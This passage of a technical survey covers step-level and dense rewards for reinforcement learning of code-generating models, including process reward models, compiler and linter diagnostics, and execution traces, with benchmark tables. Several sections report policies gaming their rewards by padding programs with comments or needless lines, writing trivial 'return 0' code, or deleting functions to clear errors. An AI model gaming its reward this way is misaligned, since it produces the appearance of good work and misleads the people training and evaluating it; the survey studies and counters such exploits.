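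If the PRM reproduces the labels in the table above for the faulty `second_largest`, the program earns 0.25 × (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.2. Each of the first nine lines earns +0.025, so the training rewards the bug and penalizes only `return second`.

The PRM also served as the starting point for PPO's value function. A model trained on completion labels already roughly predicts future reward. One objection to such a PRM is that it is partly a value model, but this is not a drawback here because PPO needs a value model.

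### Two ways to exploit the scorer

The policy learned two ways to raise its PRM reward without writing better programs. One was to add needless lines, since the original design rewarded each line with its PRM score. Dividing by the number of lines limited the total reward.

The policy could still pad programs with comments, which are easier to write than correct code and which the PRM scored like any other line. The team therefore relabelled every comment line as 0 and retrained the PRM on the new labels.

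These fixes seem to reduce the incentive without removing it. Ten harmless extra statements before the last line of `second_largest`, each scored +1, would raise the average line score from 0.8 to 0.9. Ten comments would lower it to 0.4, as intended. But if the search had put the failure at line 3, the program would average −0.6, and ten comments would raise that to −0.3. The small weights limit the gain from any such trick to a fraction of the reward for passing the tests.

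### Results with two models

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and on Doubao-Lite, an in-house ByteDance model of similar size. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, averaged over ten samples per problem.

| Training signal | Qwen: HumanEval | Qwen: MBPP | Qwen: LiveCodeBench | Doubao: HumanEval | Doubao: MBPP | Doubao: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests only | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
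| With PRM as initial value function | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| With line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| With both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using the PRM in both ways beat unit tests alone in all six columns. On LiveCodeBench, which had 612 problems in this version, the gains were about 16 problems for Qwen and 10 for Doubao-Lite. The line rewards alone gave smaller gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points. Most of Qwen's gain on this benchmark came from the better starting value function, which gave Doubao-Lite no gain. The table reports one figure per setting and no spread across training runs, so these smaller differences could be due to chance.

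Results on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems barely changed, from 1.4% to 1.7% for Qwen and from 1.7% to 1.6% for Doubao-Lite, even though dense rewards should help most on hard tasks. Qwen gained mainly on easy problems (60.9% to 66.3%) and Doubao-Lite on medium ones (7.2% to 12.0%). The training problems provide better evidence of exploration. With 30 attempts per problem, Doubao-Lite solved nearly 4 percentage points more of them after training with the PRM than after training with tests alone.

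The PRM's effect also depended on program length. It helped consistently when responses were longer than about 100 tokens, but its effect was neutral or slightly negative for shorter ones, such as `second_largest`. Dai and colleagues suggest that the policy already explores short programs well, so the PRM adds little except its own errors.

The gains also depended on which labels the PRM learned from. The team tried four selections of the data with Doubao-Lite and tested each resulting policy on LiveCodeBench.

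| PRM training data | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| No PRM (unit tests only) | 28.2 |
| All collected responses | 26.9 |
| Without tasks where every response was beyond rescue | 27.8 |
| Only tasks with mixed results | 26.9 |
| Only failing responses with a rescuable prefix | 29.8 |

Three of the four data selections made the policy worse than using no PRM. The team attributes this to tasks whose responses all pass or all fail, because the PRM can memorise the verdict for such a task without learning anything about individual lines. The selection that worked keeps only responses in which the search found a turning point, so each contains both good and bad prefixes. It was also the best of the four on the benchmark used for the headline result, so the 29.8 is somewhat optimistic. A team that copied the method without this filter could easily have concluded that line rewards do not work.

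### Keeping the other lines fixed: PRLCoder

PRLCoder, the method introduced in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, labels lines by the fixed-remainder rule. The paper has two versions with different experiments. In the February 2025 preprint, the policy is CodeT5+, with 770 million parameters, and the problems come from MBPP. The teacher model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrites lines of the reference solutions. Some rewrites are mutations, meant to change what the line does, and others are refactorings, meant to preserve it. The label for either kind depends only on whether the altered program passes its tests.

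MBPP comes with three tests per problem, and some wrong rewrites passed all three, so the team had a language model write more tests before labelling. The training examples leave out everything after the rewritten line, so the reward model scores a prefix without access to the lines that determined its label. The first three lines of `second_largest` would get a negative label under this method and almost certainly a positive one under Dai and colleagues' method.

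The trained reward model classified 76% of held-out examples correctly, compared with 56% for always answering "positive". It was correct on 84% of the positive examples but only 65% of the negative ones, so it labelled about one faulty line in three as positive. The table shows the results of using it to supply the rewards for PPO. The ORM in the second row was trained on the same rewriting data but scored whole programs. PPOCoder is an earlier method that rewards compiler and test outcomes.

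| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| ORM | 20.1 | 39.7 | 57.9 |
| PPOCoder | 18.5 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| PRLCoder | 18.7 | 43.0 | 63.8 |

PRLCoder led with 80 attempts per problem but trailed the ORM with one. The ORM made the first attempt more reliable but reduced the number of problems the policy could solve at all, while step rewards had nearly the opposite effect. The test set had only 100 problems, so the gap at pass@1 is between one and two problems. The team also got about half of the total improvement without reinforcement learning. When they used the reward model only to filter samples for ordinary fine-tuning, pass@80 reached 62.2%.

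The version of *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 uses a new policy (DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B), a new teacher (DeepSeek-R1) and new problems (APPS+, a cleaned-up version of APPS). It also adds a second training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In the running example, a pair would be `second = float("-inf")` and `second = xs[0]`, both following the same two lines. The policy therefore learns directly from the labels instead of through a reward model that gets a quarter of them wrong.

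| Method | Unit | APPS+ problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, untrained | – | 29.1 |
| StepCoder (test outcomes, PPO) | Whole program | 36.1 |
| PRLCoder with PPO | Line | 35.2 |
| PRLCoder with DPO | Line | 36.7 |
| PRLCoder with DPO | Block | 38.8 |

With PPO, the step rewards did slightly worse than StepCoder, the strongest method based on test outcomes. The team suspects that the reward model, which was again about 75% accurate, caused this. Training directly on line labels with DPO added 1.5 points, and moving from lines to blocks of statements added another 2.1. The final lead of 2.7 points over StepCoder is weak evidence for process supervision itself, because the StepCoder figure comes from that system's own paper and the results don't include DPO with whole-program labels. The choice of algorithm may therefore explain part of the lead.

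The fixed-remainder rule takes much less compute than sampling, since each label requires only one rewrite and one run of the tests. But it needs a working reference solution for every task, and it labels the teacher's mistakes instead of the policy's own. The team reports a large overlap between the errors in the rewritten code and those of the untrained policy.

### Cheaper completions

Completion labels avoid both problems but require a lot of computation. The largest dataset of Dai and colleagues contained 838,000 responses, averaging about 17 lines each. For a failing response of that length, the search tests four or five prefixes and can need up to 100 continuations.

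Using whole functions as steps reduces the computation needed for labelling because there are fewer prefixes to label. Zhang and colleagues also used a single model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to continue programs begun by three different models. This is convenient, but the labels then reflect Qwen3-Coder's chance of success, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the prefix.

A system can also save computation by processing the shared prefix once and keeping the result in memory for all the continuations. In *CARET* (2026), a method for completing code inside large repositories, a whole batch of continuations took only about 1.1 times as much computation as a single one. The conditions were favourable, with a long shared prompt and continuations of at most 64 tokens. The saving would be much smaller for a label on line 2 of a long program, because the model would still have to write the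 rest of the program for each continuation.

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, cut each attempt at only one place. Their models reason at length before answering. The method keeps the first 90% of that reasoning, samples eight continuations from there, and replaces the attempt's reward with the average reward of the eight. If an attempt's reasoning is sound but its final code has a mistake, and six of its eight continuations pass, its reward rises from 0 to 0.75. This method roughly doubles the computation used for sampling and requires no PRM.

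The results depend on where the cut is made. In tests on mathematics, keeping a quarter of the reasoning or less made the model worse, because the average then measured little more than the difficulty of the task. Keeping 99% brought much smaller gains on two of the three tests, because by then the reasoning usually contains the answer and the continuations all agree.

The method had mixed results on code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench versions 5 and 6. The large-group runs used 128 attempts per task instead of 16, which took eight times as much compute per training step.

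| Training | Nemotron-3-Nano: v5 | Nemotron-3-Nano: v6 | Qwen3-30B: v5 | Qwen3-30B: v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| GRPO | 72.5 | 70.9 | 74.4 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, large groups | 70.7 | 70.6 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Double rollout | 74.6 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 72.1 |

On version 5, double rollout beat GRPO by more than two points for each model. On version 6, it was level with GRPO for Nemotron and fell between the two GRPO runs for Qwen3. Qian and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report from each run by its total score on these same two releases, which favours every reported result but makes small gaps hard to trust. The method also doesn't show which part of an attempt was at fault, which was the original aim of step-level feedback. Every token in an attempt still receives the same advantage, so the continuations only make the verdict on the whole attempt less noisy.

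## Compiler, type-checker and linter messages as rewards

Completion labels require many extra samples and can still mark the wrong line as the mistake. Compilers, type checkers and linters use less compute and examine a program's text without running it. Most of their messages, called diagnostics, refer to a specific line, and the same text and settings produce the same diagnostics. But these tools detect only some kinds of mistake, and they miss the bug in `second_largest`.

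### What the tools can detect

A parser checks syntax by building the program's syntax tree. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression can have and reports values that don't fit where the program uses them. A linter looks for patterns that often indicate mistakes, such as undefined names, unused variables and unreachable code. Compilers for languages such as C++ check both syntax and types before they produce a runnable program.

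Diagnostics have a location because each rule applies to a particular piece of text, and the tools record where that piece begins. A failed test only shows that the final value was wrong, and any line that ran may have contributed to the error. A runtime error also requires running the program, but it gives the line where the program stopped.

The reported line is where the checker found a conflict, which may not be where the mistake is. Suppose the first line of the example declares its types with `def second_largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:`. The table compares several versions of the program.

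| Version | Parser or linter | Type checker | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 4 without its colon | Syntax error, line 4 | Syntax error, line 4 | 0 of 4 |
| `secnd` for `second` in line 8 | Undefined name, line 8 | Undefined name, line 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Original, `second = xs[0]` | No error | No error | 3 of 4 |
| Usual fix, `second = float("-inf")` | No error | Wrong return type, line 10 | 4 of 4 |
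| Other fix, `second = min(xs)` | No error | No error | 4 of 4 |
| Whole body replaced by `return 0` | No error | No error | 0 of 4 |

The type checker accepts the bug because `xs[0]` is an integer. It rejects the usual fix because −∞ is a float, and line 10 would return it if the loop never ran. The error message points to line 10, although the float comes from line 3. The error is a false alarm, because on the lists the task allows, the loop always replaces −∞ with an integer. A reward based only on type errors would therefore be higher for the faulty program than for the repaired one. Finding the bug requires evidence from running the program, such as a failed test or variable values.

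A program is well-formed if the tools accept it, and correct if it gives the right answer for every allowed input. How much of correctness the tools can check depends on the language. Rust's compiler also rejects many programs with memory errors. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a type can state the whole specification, for example "a member of the list that exactly one other member exceeds". Lean would reject the faulty program under that type, but the model would have to write a proof as well as a program.

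### Grading the kind of failure

Early designs used the type of error but not its location. *CodeRL* (2022) trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on four rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes all tests | +1.0 |

CodeRL subtracts the reward of a baseline program from each program's reward. The model writes the baseline by always choosing the most probable token. The faulty `second_largest` scores −0.3, so training makes it more likely if the baseline crashes (a difference of +0.3) and less likely if the baseline passes (a difference of −1.3).

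A second network, the critic, distributes this difference over the tokens. It learns to predict which of the four results a program will get. Each token then has the weight

(program's reward − baseline's reward) × q,

where q is the probability that the critic, at that token, assigns to the result that actually occurred.

The model solved 2.20% of the 5,000 APPS test problems with the critic and 1.62% when every token had equal weight. But it had already solved 2.00% before this stage of training, which also included more supervised training. The supervised training on its own lowered the figure to 1.50%, so the critic may have mainly offset the harm from overfitting, for a net gain of about ten problems.

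Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same four grades in their PPOCoder system. They added two terms that compare the program with a reference solution:

- matching syntax subtrees / all syntax subtrees in the reference
- matching data-flow edges / all data-flow edges in the reference

A data-flow edge records that one variable gets its value from another, as `second` does from `best` in line 6. These terms differ between failing programs, so they give the optimiser more to compare. But they reward resemblance to the reference solution, even when the code is wrong. The faulty version of `second_largest` matches almost all of the corrected one, while the correct one-line solution `return sorted(xs)[-2]` matches very little of it.

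*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a similar ladder to train Qwen3-32B to write fast programs in six languages. An answer without a program scores −0.05, a program that does not compile scores 0, one that crashes scores 0.05, and one with wrong output scores 0.10. A correct program scores between 0.15 and 1.26, depending on its speed. The main speed term is the time the new program saves over a slow baseline, divided by the time an expert's program saves. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 and the new program 6, this term is 0.5. A bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline brings the reward to 0.66.

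GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even small differences in reward between failures can produce large advantages. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, four because they don't compile and four because they crash. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.025, so the advantages are −1 and +1. With a binary outcome reward, all eight advantages would be zero.

Jing and colleagues tested variants of the reward on 306 tasks from families that were not in the training set.

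| Training reward | Tasks solved correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 11.1 |
| Full reward | 54.6 |
| Without the failure ladder | 39.5 |
| Without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5 |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9 |
| Correctness only, with no ladder | 50.0 |

The results are only weak evidence that the ladder matters. Removing it lowered the score by 15 points, but removing either speed bonus lowered it nearly as much, even though those bonuses apply only to programs that are already correct. All the runs used the same random seed, so chance may explain much of the difference, and Jing and colleagues caution that the results do not show each component to be necessary. A plain correctness reward also reached 50.0% without a ladder, but no experiment added the ladder to that reward.

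### Penalising the reported line

*RLTF* (2023) trained CodeT5 on APPS. When a program failed to compile or crashed, RLTF added a penalty to each token of the line reported in the error. The penalty was −0.3 multiplied by the number of tokens in the program and divided by the number in the line, so that the total penalty didn't depend on the line's length. In a line with a tenth of the program's tokens, each token gets −3.

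In RLTF, the type of error determines which tokens receive the penalty. Most errors, including undefined names and out-of-range indices, count against the reported line. Timeouts and endless recursion count against the whole program because no single line clearly causes them. RLTF ignores indentation errors and unclosed triple quotes because their causes are hard to locate.

This rule can still penalize a correct line. If the model leaves out `second = xs[0]`, the program crashes on [5,3,4] at the `elif` line, which reads `second` before it has a value, and that line receives the whole penalty. The original bug causes no crash, so the line penalty never applies to it.

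Adding line penalties to the graded rewards raised pass@1 from 1.37% to 1.41%, or two problems out of 5,000. The gain was larger with 1,000 attempts per problem, from 18.31% to 19.32%. In a separate test of the full method on another model, CodeGen, the share of programs with errors fell, but the share that ran and failed a test rose. RLTF interprets this to mean that the method corrects compile and runtime errors better than logic errors.

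*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several tools. A grammar checker flags invalid tokens as the model writes them. After the program is complete, the system traces each finding from the Ruff linter back to the tokens responsible. For robot programs, it does the same with physically impossible actions reported by a simulator. Each token's reward is a weighted sum of these signals. Unit-test results aren't tied to a location in the code, so the system spreads them evenly over it.

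The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. Its pass@1 on MBPP rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. The robot tasks show where the improvement occurred:

| Result on 80 robot tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Physically impossible action | 3 | 28 |
| Ran but did not complete the task | 0 | 27 |
| Success | 0 | 14 |

After training, 69 of the 80 programs got past the Python errors, but only 14 completed the task. The experiments compare the model only before and after training. No run gave the same rewards at the end of the program, so it is unknown how much token-level credit contributed. The team calls for that comparison.

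Agents can request diagnostics after every action. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, turned them into a step reward using the potential of Ng and colleagues. With no discounting, the main term is

w × (diagnostics before the action − diagnostics after it),

where w is a weight. Smaller terms cover whether an edit is safe to apply and whether the tool found the piece of code that the agent meant. With w = 0.5, removing three type errors earns 1.5. Adding an error and then fixing it earns nothing overall, which prevents the bicycle's trick of riding in circles. The reward compares counts only over the same files or range of code, so an agent can't gain by checking a smaller part of the project.

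An agent could also remove three errors by deleting the function that contains them, which earns as much reward as repairing them unless the potential is reset to zero at the end. Zhang proposes adding this reward to the one for completing the task. Zhang also proves that a step never receives a negative reward if it makes none of the tracked measures worse and causes no tool error. This property of the formula doesn't show that agents learn better from it.

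*Generative Compilation* (2026) is about compiler feedback while code is being written. Giving this feedback is harder than checking a finished file, because a prefix may fail to compile only because it is incomplete, like the prefixes of `second_largest` that stop at a colon.

### Static checks in place of tests

If diagnostics were a good enough signal, training could avoid running programs altogether. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, tested this with five rewards:

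- **Format:** whether the answer contains any code.
- **Syntax:** whether the code parses.
- **Similarity:** how closely the code resembles a reference solution.
- **Static checking:** the score from the linter Pylint, divided by 10.
- **Execution:** the share of tests passed.

They used GRPO to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder generate text from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many passes. The table shows pass@1 percentages on HumanEval (HE) and LiveCodeBench (LCB).

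| Reward | Qwen: HE | Qwen: LCB | Seed: HE | Seed: LCB | DiffuCoder: HE | DiffuCoder: LCB | Dream: HE | Dream: LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.4 | 29.7 | 84.8 | 33.4 | 65.2 | 13.4 | 70.1 | 17.4 |
| Format | 88.4 | 29.8 | 84.1 | 34.1 | 62.2 | 12.6 | 64.0 | 18.2 |
| Syntax | 89.6 | 29.5 | 84.1 | 33.2 | 49.4 | 10.0 | 66.5 | 16.7 |
| Similarity | 86.6 | 28.0 | 84.1 | 33.6 | 68.9 | 7.1 | 64.0 | 18.8 |
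| Static checking | 85.4 | 30.0 | 85.4 | 33.7 | 67.7 | 15.5 | 73.8 | 18.9 |
| Execution | 91.5 | 29.1 | 84.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 12.3 | 68.3 | 19.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to execution. Across five benchmarks and four models, static checking scored higher than execution in 12 of 20 comparisons, lower in seven and equal in one. Training the two left-to-right models also took about half as long with static checking, because it didn't require running the tests.

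This result is surprising for a score that would rate the faulty `second_largest` as highly as its usual fix, and it may not hold generally. The team chose hard problems because tests give the sparsest rewards there, which favours alternatives to test rewards. Each setting had only one random seed, and many of the differences are small. Seed-Coder's gain on HumanEval, for example, is a single problem. DiffuCoder's gain on LiveCodeBench also depended on how hard the training problems were. Static checking raised its score from 13.4% to 15.5% after training on hard problems, but lowered it to 12.2% with medium problems and 11.5% with easy ones.

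### Programs that satisfy only the checker

The easiest way to avoid diagnostics is to write very little. `return 0` has no syntax errors, returns the right type, and never crashes. On the RLPF ladder it gets 0.10, the same as the faulty `second_largest` and more than a nearly finished program that crashes on its last line.

It is unclear how often models learn this trick. The syntax reward lowered DiffuCoder's score on all five benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited a reward that was too easy to satisfy, but they did not examine its programs to confirm this.

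Shojaee and colleagues found no sign that PPOCoder had switched to trivial code when it filled in the last 25 tokens of Python functions. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, and average similarity to the original code also rose slightly. They credit the penalty for drifting from the starting model with preventing trivial code. The share of completions that exactly matched the original stayed at 42.6%. Some of the others may have been correct, but the task had no tests to check them.

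The usual remedy is to use diagnostics to supplement the final test result, not to replace it. Adding the rewards together may still let a faulty program outscore a correct one. PPOCoder adds its two similarity terms to the graded reward without weights. Suppose the faulty `second_largest` matches 90% of the reference on each term and the correct `sorted` solution matches 10%. The faulty program then earns −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5, and the correct one earns 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

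Masud and colleagues therefore recommend treating correctness as a constraint, rather than using a weighted sum in which other scores can make up for failed tests. RLPF does this by giving correct programs a reward of at least 0.15 and failing programs at most 0.10.

Another option is to introduce the rewards in stages. Ouyang and colleagues used format, syntax, static checking and execution in that order, advancing once the model scored well enough on the current reward. On HumanEval, DiffuCoder reached 64.6% this way, compared with 57.3% when they summed the same four rewards from the start. For Qwen the figures were 90.2% and 87.2%. Neither model did better with staged rewards than with its best single reward.

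Even a strict constraint has no effect when every attempt at a task fails. Diagnostics and crashes then determine which programs training reinforces, so `return 0` can still score higher than a more serious attempt.

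## Runtime states as evidence of where a program goes wrong

Static checks miss the bug in line 3 of `second_largest`, which appears only in the variables' values when the program runs. An execution trace records which lines ran, in what order, and what values the variables held. Researchers have used traces to decide which parts of a program to reward and to help models repair programs that failed.

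### What a trace contains

Python can call a recording function each time execution reaches a new line. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, collect traces this way. The recorder notes the line number and the current value of each variable, and the order of the lines reveals which branches the program took. On [5,3,4], the faulty program produces this trace:

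| Stage | Lines run | `x` | `best` | `second` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 2, 3 | – | 5 | 5 |
| First pass | 4, 5, 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Second pass | 4, 5, 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| End | 4, 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 (returned) |

Lines 6, 7 and 9 never run, and both variables stay at 5 throughout.

Adnan and Kuhn compare the possible kinds of feedback by their mutual information I with the faulty line L, which is the average number of bits by which the feedback reduces uncertainty about L:

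I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; returned value) ≤ I(L; trace).

The order holds because, for a given test, the trace determines the returned value and the returned value determines the verdict. If all ten lines are equally suspect, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a pass-or-fail verdict can remove at most one bit. The inequality limits only the information a trace could add, and a model may fail to find the useful part of a long trace. Traces also grow with every pass through a loop. Rahmani (2026) studied a model trained to predict traces in *Debugging Code World Models* and found that 4% of its traces for HumanEval programs exceeded a budget of 8,000 tokens, although the programs are short.

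### Deciding that a state is wrong

A trace shows that `second` is 5 but not whether that value is an error. Judging that requires a standard for what the value should have been. One such standard is an invariant, a property that should hold at a given point in every run. A programmer can write an invariant into the code as an assertion, which stops the program if the property doesn't hold. The standard can also be the trace of a reference program or a model's assessment based on the task description.

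| Standard | First state it rejects on [5,3,4] |
|---|---|
| The test's own assertion | The returned value, 5 |
| Loose invariant: once the program has seen two numbers, `second` is the second largest so far | `second` = 5 after x = 3, when it should be 3 |
| Strict invariant: the same, and `second` is −∞ until then | `second` = 5 after line 3 |
| Trace of the corrected program | `second` = 5 after line 3, where the reference has −∞ |
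| A model's judgement | Depends on the model |

The choice of invariant changes which line is blamed. The loose invariant first fails after lines 4, 5 and 8 have run, so a penalty on the most recent lines would miss line 3. The strict invariant fails right after line 3, but it also fails on the three tests that the program passes. Adnan and Kuhn explain this with an older model of software faults, in which a fault causes a failure only if the faulty line runs, the line corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. On [1,2,3], the wrong value from line 3 never reaches the output.

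A reference trace has a different weakness, because it describes one algorithm and a task may have many. On [5,3,4], the other fix, `second = min(xs)`, sets `second` to 3 where the reference has −∞. Comparing states would therefore reject this line, even though the program passes every test. The correct solution `return sorted(xs)[-2]` has no variable `second` to compare.

### Excluding lines that did not run

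*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoided the need for a standard by using only coverage, the record of which lines the tests ran. It trained a model by PPO with the same four graded rewards as CodeRL, but left out of the training loss every token that the tests did not execute, because code that never ran cannot have affected the result. In one of the paper's examples, a test input ran only 75% of a reference solution.

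Based on [5,3,4] alone, this mask would remove the penalty from lines 6, 7 and 9 and keep it on the other seven. But every line runs in at least one of the four tests, so a mask based on all four would not remove it from any line.

StepCoder also uses a curriculum. Early in training, the model receives most of a reference solution and writes only the end. For `second_largest`, it might receive the first seven lines of the corrected version and write the rest. Once the model succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back towards the beginning of the program. The table shows how much each component helped on APPS+.

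| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 31.7 |
| PPO with masking | 34.6 |
| PPO with curriculum | 35.5 |
| PPO with both | 36.1 |

Masking added 2.9 points on its own but only 0.6 on top of the curriculum, or about 11 of the roughly 1,840 test problems.

### Checking values block by block

LDB, a debugging system by Zhong and colleagues, relies on a model to judge whether each block of a program is correct. The model sees the variable values before and after the block, explains its verdict, and then rewrites the program. LDB repeats this until the program passes the visible tests, for up to ten rounds. If a trace has more than ten blocks, LDB keeps only the first five and the last five.

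In one case, the task was to check that a list is in ascending order and contains no number more than twice. The program wrongly rejected [1,2,2,3,3,4]. The model marked the first five blocks, which compared neighbouring numbers, as correct and the sixth, which tested `lst.count(x) > 1`, as incorrect. Changing the 1 to a 2 fixed the program.

Zhong and colleagues compared LDB with two versions of Self-Debugging, an earlier method that uses no recorded values. The figures are the percentages of problems that GPT-3.5 solved with each method. TransCoder is a set of C++ programs to translate into Python.

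| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | TransCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugging | 73.8 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| Model explains its code | 81.1 | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| Model works out the trace itself | 80.5 | 72.6 | 86.1 |
| LDB | 82.9 | 76.0 | 87.7 |

Most of the improvement did not require a real trace. Recorded values added 1.6 to 1.8 points over the better of the two alternatives, or three problems on HumanEval. With StarCoder, a weaker model, LDB solved only one more HumanEval problem than the model solved without debugging.

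GPT-4 judged that LDB had identified the faulty block in 93.7% of HumanEval cases. But GPT-4 reviewed only programs that LDB later repaired, so LDB's accuracy across all failing programs is probably lower. Anyone using LDB's verdicts as training rewards would need to know this overall accuracy.

### Turning traces into training credit

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) introduces EGCA, a training method that runs a failing program and a reference solution on the first test that the program fails. A separate language model compares the two traces and picks the earliest point where they diverge. If the attempt's advantage is A and the code at that point has n tokens, each of those tokens gets A/n and all the others get zero. In the faulty `second_largest`, line 3 should therefore get the whole penalty.

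EGCA makes this comparison only when the two programs have a similar structure. It also has a model extract constraints from the reference, such as which data structures to use, and gives no reward to a program that breaks them. If the constraints for `second_largest` required a single pass through the list, the correct `sorted` solution would get no reward. Kumar and colleagues say such cases appear to be rare and suggest exempting programs that pass all the tests.

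They tested whether the location matters by moving the credit elsewhere.

| Where the credit goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the program | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| A random point that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| The last divergence | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| The earliest divergence | 82.1 | 68.9 |

The earliest divergence did best on both benchmarks, though on HumanEval it beat a random point by only four problems. The gain also depended on which model compared the traces. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model comparing them, the policy reached 78.9% on HumanEval, no better than with evenly spread credit. Kumar and colleagues stress that this is far above the small model's own 70.7%, so the policy can't simply have copied it. But the policy had already scored 78.6% before training, so the comparison is weak evidence about where the gains came from.

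*BoostAPR* takes its labels from stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress when an error occurs, so it needs no reference program. If a patch fails, the edited lines that appear in the trace get a negative label and unrelated edits stay neutral. If a patch passes, all its edits get a positive label. A scorer trained on these labels then divides each patch's reward among its edits.

Over three training runs, this raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from GitHub projects, from 38.3% to 40.7%. On Defects4J, a set of Java bugs, the share rose from 19.2% to 24.8%. Stack-trace labels matched human ones 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the cruder labels that *BoostAPR* used when the stack trace was unclear. The gain was larger where trace evidence was strong (3.6 points) than where it was weak (1.1 points).

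Stack traces are most useful for crashes. When the test on [5,3,4] fails, `second_largest` has already returned, so the stack trace contains the test but not the function.

Some faults involve several pieces of code. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a training environment that starts from the code implicated in a failure and adds the functions, event handlers and variables connected to it. Tokens in the implicated code and tokens in the connected code then get separate weights in training.

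### Generated assertions

Fault localisation is the search for the lines that cause a failure. The spectrum-based kind gives each line a suspiciousness score based on which tests ran it, and *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (2025) passes such scores to a repair model. In the common Ochiai formula, a line's score is

(failing tests that run it) / √(all failing tests × all tests that run it).

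In the running example, line 3 scores 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.5. Line 8 scores 1/√(1 × 3) ≈ 0.58, because [1,2,3] never reaches it. The formula therefore ranks line 8 above the line with the bug.

*SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to values instead of coverage. A language model writes invariants, which are properties that should hold at particular points in the program. SemLoc inserts them as checks and counts the tests that violate each one. The strict invariant for `second_largest` is the better guide to line 3, but it would score only 0.5 because all four tests violate it. The loose one would score 1 because only the failing test violates it.

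SemLoc therefore also tests possible fixes. A model rewrites a suspect line, and the line counts as confirmed if the program then passes all the tests. This shows that changing the line is sufficient, but not that it is the only place for a fix, since the program would also pass with a new condition in line 8.

SemLoc's evaluation covered 809 real bugs. In 185 of the programs, coverage could not separate the faulty line from at least half of the other lines that ran. Violated checks ranked the faulty line first in 40.9% of those programs, compared with 2.2% for coverage. Over the whole evaluation, the full system ranked the faulty line first 81.4% of the time, but a model given the same information in a single question did so 82.0% of the time.

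A fix that passes the tests helps identify which of SemLoc's answers to trust. About two-thirds of its top answers came with such a fix, and 93.6% of those answers were correct. Lines confirmed this way could serve as step labels, although Yang and colleagues used them only to find bugs.

### Whether traces help models repair programs

Adnan and Kuhn compared trace-based repair with simply trying again. They began with tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in six attempts at ordinary repair, and where the last program gave a wrong answer instead of crashing. Each task then got up to six more attempts. In one condition, the model repaired its program using a trace of the first failing test, written into the code as comments. In the other, it wrote six new programs without feedback.

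| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved with traces | Solved with new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 227 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 | 29 |

(The paper's abstract gives the BigCodeBench rate with traces as 26.7%, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%.)

On BigCodeBench, traces cut the share of repairs that resubmitted identical code from 28% to 8%. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, benefited most, solving 58 tasks with traces and 34 without. The experiment did not include the much stronger models of 2026.

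LiveCodeBench hides some of its tests, so a model cannot trace runs on those inputs. But traces gave almost no benefit on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that most failures there come from a wrong algorithm, in which case the trace accurately records a program built on the wrong idea. They did not classify the failures to confirm this. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that LDB and related systems repair code locally and overlook different strategies.

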